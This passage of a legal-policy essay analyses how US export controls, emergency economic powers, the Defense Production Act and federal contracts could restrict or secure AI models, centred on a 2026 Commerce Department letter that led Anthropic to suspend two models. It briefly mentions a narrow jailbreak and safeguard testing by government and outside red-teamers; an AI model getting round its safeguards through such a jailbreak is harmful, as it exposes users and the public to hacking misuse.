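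Because ignoring such an order would risk criminal charges, a developer would probably obey under protest and ask a judge within days to block it. The threat of an order may work without a lawsuit, as both Baker and Rozenshtein point out. The June request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 cited no DPA power, but a company that has seen a defense secretary threaten a rival may give such a request more weight.

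A president who wanted safer models would face many of the same difficulties. He could contract for a more secure version of a model, and Title I might require the developer to accept and prioritize the contract. But the developer could still sell the original version to everyone else. Title I compels companies to supply things, so it is a poor basis for ordering a developer to withhold a model from the public.

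## Export controls on AI models

The DPA is a poor tool for keeping a model off the market, but export controls are designed to stop transfers. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive items to foreigners. In June 2026 the department used the act against two of Anthropic's models, and Americans also lost access to them.

### The control list and the licence

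The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls most weapons separately. The Commerce Control List has more than 3,000 entries, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They include advanced AI chips and some DNA synthesizers. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and the destination, so a chip may need one for China but not for Canada. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications alongside BIS.

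Items not on the list can still need a licence because of who will use them. For example, an exporter needs one if it knows its product will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, if a chip designer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not programs converted into machine code. US citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons.

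BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export needs a licence. These letters take effect at once. In August 2022, BIS used one to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not publish these letters, that they usually concern specific buyers, and that a public rule often follows.

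A person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government can also impose civil penalties without having to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law.

### Why the public and the courts have little say

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most of the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. For that work, the department does not have to take public comment on new rules, and those affected lack the usual right to challenge an agency in court. Advance notice of a control would give foreign buyers time to stock up, and courts have traditionally left decisions about export controls to the president.

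The department often invites comments anyway, but sometimes only after a rule takes effect. In November 2026 it restricted the use of advanced chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A company can still argue in court that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but the second argument is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. The court held that ECRA ruled out an ordinary challenge, so Esquel had to show that the department had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. A company may also get less help from *Loper Bright*, because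 the Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, shortly after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners whom Anthropic employed in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

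The letter's two legal grounds were a section of ECRA on emerging technologies essential to national security and the regulation on foreign military intelligence. That regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain an item. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick pointed to possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. But Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

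Officials later gave other explanations. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amazon had raised those concerns, warning the government about jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, not BIS, does such evaluations.

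These accounts are compatible, but they do not carry equal legal weight. The regulation Lutnick cited addresses the risk that a foreign intelligence service obtains an item. A company's poor response to a warning could increase that risk, but would not by itself justify a licence requirement.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar ones without a jailbreak.

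Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute.

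Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. But the government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found something worse or thought that even a narrow jailbreak was too dangerous in a model this capable.

### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign connections would not have been enough. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic had to know each user's citizenship or immigration status, which online services normally don't ask for. Even checking passports would not have shown which foreigners had green cards.

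Business customers made this harder because an American company may have foreign staff who share its account or use software built on the model. Anthropic had to comply the same evening, and it could face criminal penalties for willful violations and civil penalties even for innocent mistakes. It said in its statement that it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

With more time, a developer could check identities and sell a restricted model only to people who prove their status. That might work for a few hundred companies, but it would be far more difficult for a consumer product like Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

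### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick found appropriate safeguards in place and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not elaborate, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

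On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after reviewing its national security concerns. The public still does not know what Anthropic changed or promised in return.

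An Anthropic customer sued over the controls, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting tools for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada. On 23 June it filed a complaint in federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under ECRA and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on the controls.

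### Was the letter lawful?

The government had to show that using a model over the internet is an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Congress had not passed the bill by November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

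The government could reply that the model's answers themselves transfer technology. If a foreign spy uses a model to write working attack code, that code is arguably something export controls can cover. But this argument would justify controlling certain answers more readily than banning all foreigners from using the model, even for harmless tasks such as recipes and homework.

The letter also had to identify a controlled item. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown says the letter never identified that item.

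Its two legal grounds also fit its scope poorly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that the department restricted all foreign nationals under a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries. The government might justify a worldwide rule by saying that a Chinese agent could open an account through a third country, but that does less to explain a ban on Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

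Lutnick's citation of the section on emerging technologies raises a more serious problem. The section allows interim controls, including letters to individual companies, on technologies that several agencies have jointly identified as essential to national security, and it requires the identification process to include public comment. The department asked for comments in 2018 on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that notice did not identify any particular model. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had no interagency review and needed none. That is normal for is-informed letters, but it does not meet the interagency requirement in the section Lutnick cited.

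This is probably the best argument against the letter, because it relies on the kind of specific statutory command that the court required in *Esquel*. The remote-access argument affects more companies, but it depends partly on BIS's past advice, which the agency can change.

No court has rejected the letter, so the government can still use it as a threat. At a July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to take part in the voluntary review process. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stay out, and that the industry now knows this. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

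### The January 2025 rule on model weights

On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly controlled chips but also added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The new entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. Sending those weights abroad generally required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also applied to weights that companies produced abroad with advanced American chips.

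The rule did not cover published weights. It also controlled copies of the weights rather than use of the model, so a foreign customer could still send questions to a model on an American server. The June 2026 letter instead restricted use itself. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of the export laws.

In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on chips removed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government also removed the provision on weights produced abroad. Many accounts nonetheless describe the May 2025 announcement as a rescission.

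As of early December 2026, the control list has no entry specifically for the weights of frontier models. BIS could add one quickly, and Mayer Brown suggests using an existing category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. An entry based on published technical thresholds would at least let every developer determine whether it needed a licence. Anthropic's competitors had no such guidance in June.

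### What happened with encryption

The government has controlled software exports before, with limited success. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, the department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. His order said the government was controlling the software for what it could do, not for any information it might convey. A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, who had challenged the controls, under both the old rules and the new ones. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one.

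The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning that a speaker needs official permission before speaking. The First Amendment allows very few prior restraints, and only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no real court review. The panel limited its ruling to source code and said that not all software is speech.

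Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over posting encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department said that he could export a printed book chapter containing code, but needed a licence to put the programs online. In April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said that the government could regulate what code does if it had a strong enough reason, and sent the case back to the trial court.

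Early rulings in Bernstein's case held the encryption rules unconstitutional, but the appeals court later withdrew its 1999 opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the larger panel never ruled. Only the decision in Junger's case survives as appellate precedent, and it did not decide whether the controls were unlawful. The Institute for Law & AI's statement that courts struck down the rules as unconstitutional is therefore true only of the early Bernstein rulings.

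The government had meanwhile relaxed its controls in stages. In 1996 it allowed easier exports of software with 56-bit keys, but only for companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition. In January 2000 it allowed retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and let people post open source code online if they notified the government. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who sold strong encryption freely.

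### From source code to model weights

The encryption cases help AI developers most when they want to publish. Posting open weights is close to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do, which was to share work so that others could study and improve it. The export regulations also generally exclude software that its owner has published for anyone to redistribute. BIS could narrow that exclusion for powerful models without first taking public comments, but requiring a licence to publish would face the same objections as in 1999.

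Model weights have a weaker claim to free speech protection than source code. The Institute for Law & AI argues that weights are purely functional, since they tell a computer what to do and no person can read them. This is slightly overstated, because researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but most people who download them want to run the model. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but upheld the order because it targeted what the program did. A judge could apply the same reasoning to weights that help people attack computer networks.

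A developer that keeps its weights secret has an even weaker free speech claim. Copying the weights to a data center in Singapore, for example, moves a valuable asset without communicating anything to anyone. The government could probably require a licence for such a transfer if it used the right procedure. The January 2025 rule covered transfers of this kind.

It is less clear how the encryption cases apply to hosted models such as Fable 5, because neither case involved a service that answers questions while the program stays on the owner's servers. Americans have a right to receive information as well as to speak, but courts have not decided how far that right covers text that a model writes. If the right applies, the June letter had many of the faults that the Bernstein panel found, including wide discretion, no stated deadline and little access to a court. The government would answer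 that it was restricting a hacking tool.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software. That claim would have been awkward because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never released the model itself. The government would also have been in an awkward position, because it was treating access as a transfer of the model. If users received only answers, Anthropic could more simply have argued that it had exported nothing.

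Encryption controls became less effective in the 1990s as foreign companies sold the same products, and that lesson may matter more than the court rulings. Many of the best open AI models are already Chinese, so a ban on American open weights would have a limited effect unless the American models were clearly ahead. ECRA requires the government to consider foreign development of a technology and the likely effectiveness of a control when it identifies an emerging technology.

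### Security standards through licence conditions

Export controls give the department no direct power over a purely domestic service. If a developer stores its weights in Virginia, employs only citizens and green-card holders, and sells only to customers with the same status, it exports nothing and needs no licence, however bad its security is. If foreign hackers steal the weights, the theft alone does not show that the developer exported them illegally. BIS cannot use ECRA to order such a company to test its model, hire guards or encrypt its servers.

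Most leading developers sell worldwide, rent data centers abroad and employ many foreign researchers. If their models needed export licenses, BIS could attach conditions, and a company that broke one would be violating the export regulations. A license to keep weights in a foreign data center could require the developer to meet a RAND security level, limit which employees can copy the weights and report break-ins. The January 2025 rule similarly tied some of its permissions to security requirements for overseas data centers.

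Licence conditions on foreign employees could affect more of a company's American operations. A developer that needs a licence for a foreign engineer in San Francisco to work with its weights might have to log the engineer's access and keep the weights on separate machines. Using one secure system for all employees would be simpler than running a separate, less secure one for Americans. The department could therefore raise security at home without setting a domestic standard.

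A licence condition is easier to defend if it concerns the transfer that needs the licence. For example, BIS could reasonably require protection for a copy of a model's weights exported to Singapore. If it required the same for every copy in Virginia, it would have to argue that poor security at home lets foreign spies obtain the weights the licence is meant to keep from them. That argument makes sense when the copies are identical, but no court has considered it.

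The June episode shows that the government can obtain commitments from a developer without a formal condition. Lutnick relaxed the controls after Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards, but neither side has published the terms. If those commitments are not licence conditions, the department may have no way to penalise a breach except by reimposing the controls.

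## Emergency economic powers and the review of foreign technology

Export controls mainly cover what leaves the country. A president who wants to keep a foreign AI model out, or to stop Americans from dealing with its maker, would more likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most American sanctions. The Institute for Law & AI reports that 65 of the 71 emergencies declared between 1976 and 2024 relied only or mainly on IEEPA.

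### From threat to order

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (U.S. Congress, 1977) gives the president powers to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. To use them, the president must declare a national emergency over the threat and report the reasons to Congress. The powers can be used only against the declared threat, so a new threat requires a new declaration.

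The president can then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. His orders bind anyone under American jurisdiction, including the American party to a deal. For example, he could forbid a cloud company in Oregon from hosting a Chinese developer's model for that developer, even if all the servers are in Oregon.

The President can also demand business records and sworn reports about such dealings. Anyone who willfully violates an order faces the same criminal penalties as under the export control statute. Civil penalties can reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

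A president can easily declare an emergency, but Congress can terminate one only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including the first, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. In the 2026 tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration at all. Most lawsuits therefore concern whether IEEPA allows the particular order rather than whether an emergency exists.

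### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, was a dispute over tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then put tariffs on imports from every trading partner. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. He relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

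The six justices who held that this power does not include tariffs relied mainly on the statute's text. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign property, such as block, prohibit and regulate, but it does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Because IEEPA covers imports and exports in the same words, the government's reading would also have let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

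The ruling rules out a tax on foreign AI services under IEEPA, but it does little to protect a foreign developer from a ban. The Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. To illustrate what the statute's verbs mean, it cited earlier orders that blocked imports or prohibited transactions, including a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. An order against a Chinese AI company would resemble those earlier orders.

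The ruling is a bigger obstacle for a president who wants to use IEEPA in a new way at home. The six justices in the majority split over the major questions doctrine, but all six saw "strong evidence" against the tariff power in the fact that no president had ever found it in IEEPA. No president has used the statute to license American AI models either, so an order that did so would meet the same objection, even from judges who dislike the doctrine.

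### Information and the TikTok cases

IEEPA also bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of information and informational materials. Congress added the exemption for information and informational materials in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it added compact discs and CD-ROMs to the exemption's list of examples and made the exemption apply to any format.

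The exemption for informational materials became important in August 2020, when Trump issued an order against TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Trump said the app could give China data on Americans and spread Chinese propaganda. The Commerce Department then published five prohibitions covering app stores, web hosting, two other kinds of internet service, and the use of TikTok's code in other software. The department said it was restricting only deals between businesses, but together the prohibitions would have shut down an app with over 100 million American users.

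Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to take effect. On 30 October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked all five prohibitions in a case brought by three TikTok creators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) explains that she considered the app's short videos "expressive and informative", and so covered by the exemption. Nichols blocked the remaining four prohibitions on 7 December. All three rulings were preliminary and found that the challengers would probably win.

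The two judges read the word "indirectly" differently. Beetlestone looked at the effect of the prohibitions and found that, whatever the government called them, they would stop Americans from using the app to exchange informational materials (ASIL Insights, 2021). In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Nichols asked what the government was trying to control. Under his test, an order that burdens speech only as a side effect is lawful. He cited a 1991 case in which an appeals court let the government restrict travel to Cuba because the aim was to deprive Cuba of hard currency, even though a businessman needed to go there to buy political posters.

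TikTok won under Nichols's test too, because the government had stated in its own documents that it wanted to stop propaganda and the flow of users' data to China. That data included the text, images, video and audio that people shared. Nichols also found that the prohibitions probably violated the exemption for personal communications. The government argued that users' messages were valuable to TikTok, but Nichols replied that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress had expressly protected.

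The WeChat ruling of 19 September 2020 is often grouped with these cases, but it rested on different grounds. WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, had 19 million regular users in the United States. Some of them argued that Trump's order against the app violated IEEPA and the First Amendment. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020), the judge blocked the order because the users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. Many Chinese speakers had no practical substitute for the app. Goldman's *WeChat Executive Order Enjoined Because (Of Course) It's Unconstitutional* reports that the judge found little evidence that a complete ban would address the government's security concerns, and that she pointed to narrower options such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

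President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Congress could pass that law because the exemptions in IEEPA limit only the president's power under IEEPA.

### Does the exemption cover AI?

No court has decided whether the exemption covers AI models, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether sending model weights overseas would qualify. The statute lists CD-ROMs, which helps developers because it shows that Congress meant to protect digital files as well as paper. But every example in the statute is something people read, watch or listen to. People mostly run model weights rather than read them, so a court might see them as closer to machinery than to a film.

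A chatbot that answers questions over the internet has a better claim, because its answers are text and images, and a ban on a Chinese chatbot would stop Americans from receiving them. Under Beetlestone's test, that effect could be enough to defeat the ban. Under Nichols's test, the government would have more room if its documents showed concern about hidden malicious code or hacking rather than the content of the chatbot's answers. Officials would weaken the government's case if they complained about Chinese censorship in those answers, as they did about censorship on TikTok.

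The exemption excludes exports of items that are separately controlled under certain export laws. Putting model weights back on the export control list might therefore remove their protection, although the exclusion cites a 1979 act that Congress has largely replaced.

### Reviewing foreign technology

The TikTok and WeChat orders relied on an emergency that Trump had declared on 15 May 2019 in Executive Order 13873. That order prohibits transactions in information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, if the transactions pose an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security. It directs the Commerce Department to identify these transactions.

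The Commerce Department's rules for reviewing foreign technology transactions took effect in March 2021. They named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as foreign adversaries. The department can begin a review on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency. If officials find an unacceptable risk, they consult other agencies and send the company an initial determination. The company has 30 days to respond or propose safeguards. After a second round of consultation, the department can allow the transaction, allow it with conditions or prohibit it.

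The Commerce Department first used this process to ban a company in the case of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The government had already removed Kaspersky's products from federal networks in 2017, but private companies and individuals could still buy them. The Justice Department referred the company for review in 2021, and the Commerce Department announced its final determination on 20 June 2024.

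The Commerce Department determined that the Russian government could direct Kaspersky's operations. Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer, so the company could collect sensitive files, install malicious code or withhold updates that protect against new attacks. Other companies built Kaspersky's code into products sold under their own names, and their customers might not know it was there. It was enough that Kaspersky could do these things and that Russia could make it do them. The department did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of them to American customers.

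The ban took effect in two stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not sell its antivirus and cybersecurity software to new American customers. From 29 September, it could not send updates to existing ones, and other companies could not resell the software or build it into their products. Existing users had about 100 days after the announcement to find a replacement. They could legally keep using the software, but it would become steadily less useful without updates.

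Kaspersky denied that it was a threat and said the department had relied on theoretical concerns. It had proposed letting an independent third party verify its products, but the department decided that no safeguards would be enough. The company began closing its American business in July, and no court ruled on the ban.

The Kaspersky ban was easier to defend than the orders against TikTok because it was much harder to argue that the government was restricting information. Antivirus software does not carry videos or messages between its users, and the department exempted Kaspersky's threat reports and training where they were purely informational or educational.

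The same process could work well against a foreign AI company. A Chinese developer's coding assistant might have broad access to an American company's files and could insert flaws into that company's software, and Beijing can direct the developer. The department found similar risks with Kaspersky. A ban could also cover American companies that build the assistant into their own products. The department can also write rules for a whole class of technology, as it did in January 2025 for Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars.

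Open models would be harder to control than Kaspersky's software, which the department could make less useful by cutting off its updates. A model whose weights are already on thousands of American computers will keep working without its developer. The department could forbid companies to use or host the model, but it would have to find the copies. Those companies could also argue that the exemption for informational materials covers the model, an argument Kaspersky's customers lacked.

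A company that loses a review can bring an ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, as TikTok did. That gives foreign technology companies a clearer route to court than American exporters have under the export control statute. But the process is poorly suited to a model that developers may replace within months. Kaspersky had been referred for review by the start of 2022, and its sales and updates did not end until September 2024, nearly three years later.

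### Identifying foreign cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. The order relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

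Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI training to this plan in October 2023. Export controls kept the best American chips out of China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in an American data center. The department published a proposed rule covering both orders on 29 January 2024. According to the Institute for Law & AI, each cloud company would have had to:

- verify the identities of its foreign customers and keep records about them;
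- make sure that foreign companies reselling its services did the same;
- report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of an advanced model useful for malicious cyber activity.

The plan fit IEEPA better than most proposals for AI. Each customer was foreign, the rented computing power was the property being regulated, and the statute expressly allows the president to demand records and reports. The institute found the plan much less controversial than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to question American developers.

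The practical difficulty would have been telling foreign customers from American ones. To identify its foreign customers, a cloud company would need to ask every customer something about where they live or who owns them. A foreign company could also use an American front company. Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when it had to exclude foreigners from its models within hours.

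The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left Executive Order 13984 in place, so the department could still require identity checks. The department's November 2026 export rule on chips in data centers addressed part of the same problem.

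### How far the powers reach at home

IEEPA is much weaker against an American company that develops a model in the United States and sells it to Americans. If no foreigner has an interest in the model or the sale, the president has no transaction to regulate under it. Executive Order 13873 does not apply to this case either, because it covers technology from foreign adversaries.

Most leading developers have foreign customers, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests the president could require safety evaluations before a developer sells subscriptions abroad. A developer might then find it easier to evaluate every model than to keep a separate version for Americans. But the order would be a new use of emergency powers, as the tariffs were, and that counted against them. The developer could also argue that selling a chatbot's answers to foreigners is exporting information. Even if the order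 survived a legal challenge, a company could avoid it by giving up its foreign sales.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that works under a section of the DPA, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can negotiate security conditions or recommend that the president block a deal. The institute counted six deals that presidents blocked between 2012 and 2024, all involving Chinese buyers and three involving chip companies. A developer that wanted to sell a large stake to a foreign fund might have to agree to protect its model weights better, but a developer with only American investors would not.

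Government lawyers could argue that the risk of model theft supplies the foreign link that IEEPA requires. Foreign intelligence services want the weights of the best American models. If one of them stole a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, the danger to Americans would come from abroad. The president could declare an emergency over such theft, or rely on the existing one over foreign cyberattacks, and order every frontier developer to meet a security standard. The government could add that regulating after a theft is pointless, because nobody can take back a copy of the weights.

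This argument probably satisfies the requirement of a foreign threat. But IEEPA separately requires property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a spy who wants to steal a model does not yet have an interest in it. The government has long read the phrase "any interest" broadly, and it could point to a developer's foreign shareholders or customers. That would cover some companies, but it would be a weak basis for controlling how they guard every copy of their weights in the United States. If one foreign shareholder were enough, the president could regulate the internal security of almost any large American company by declaring an emergency. A court that held that the power to "regulate" does not include tariffs would be unlikely to accept such a broad reading of "any interest".

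The president would have much more power after the theft of a model. He could freeze the thieves' American assets, forbid American cloud companies to host the stolen model for them, and ban Americans from buying services that run on it. Obama's 2015 executive order already allows sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets through cyberattacks. None of these measures would require the developer to improve its security.

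## Federal contracts as a way to set security standards

Federal agencies already use contracts to make thousands of companies protect sensitive data, and they could use them to make AI developers protect model weights. The president's emergency powers apply to an American developer mainly through its dealings with foreigners, but contract terms can apply to any developer that accepts them in exchange for government money. In 2026 the Pentagon also used its buying power to try to remove a developer's restrictions on how the military could use its model.

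### Why a buyer can ask for more

The government needs a law to give citizens orders they must obey, but a seller can decline a federal contract. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may decide whom to buy from and on what terms. Just as a bank can require its software supplier to encrypt its servers, the Treasury can require the same without a statute about encryption.

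The Constitution still limits how officials use this freedom. In a 1996 case, a Kansas trash hauler said that county officials had ended his contract because he criticized them. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer.

An agency can write security terms into its own contracts. A president who wants one rule for every agency usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets him set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter had barred companies from federal contracts worth more than $5 million unless they followed his voluntary limits on wages and prices, and unions sued. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order. It found a "sufficiently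 close nexus" between the limits and the act's goals because the government would probably pay less if contractors held down their costs. The court added that its ruling did not give the president unlimited power.

Most of the appeals courts that considered President Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors ruled against it. In September 2021 he told agencies to require contractors, which employ about a fifth of American workers, to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so the government's projects would cost less. Appeals courts in Cincinnati, New Orleans and Atlanta refused to let the mandate take effect against the states and companies that had sued. The Cincinnati judges read the Procurement Act as letting a president make the government's purchasing system more efficient, but not the companies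 it buys from. The New Orleans judges relied on the major questions doctrine and objected that the mandate governed workers' private medical decisions. An appeals court in San Francisco sided with Biden in April 2023, but he ended the mandate the next month, and the court later withdrew its decision.

A security clause for AI models would be easier to defend than the vaccine mandate for federal contractors because it concerns the quality of what the government buys. An agency that relies on a model has an obvious interest in preventing spies from tampering with it. The argument is weaker for models that developers sell only to private customers.

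### How security terms work today

Since the end of 2017, defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, they must limit who can use each system and keep records of what users do. They also have to report a cyberattack within 72 hours of discovering it.

For years, defense contractors mostly assessed their own compliance with security requirements. A Pentagon certification program that began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025 is adding outside checks in stages. A company that handles only basic contract information still assesses itself against 15 requirements each year. Most companies with more sensitive information will need an accredited private assessor to certify them every three years, a stage the Pentagon scheduled to begin on 10 November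 2026. For the most sensitive programs, government assessors check 24 further requirements. At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

Cloud services go through a separate program called FedRAMP. An independent assessor tests the service, an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risks, and the provider continues to submit security evidence afterwards. FedRAMP's High level has required more than 400 security controls. Federal officials authorized Anthropic's Claude at that level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

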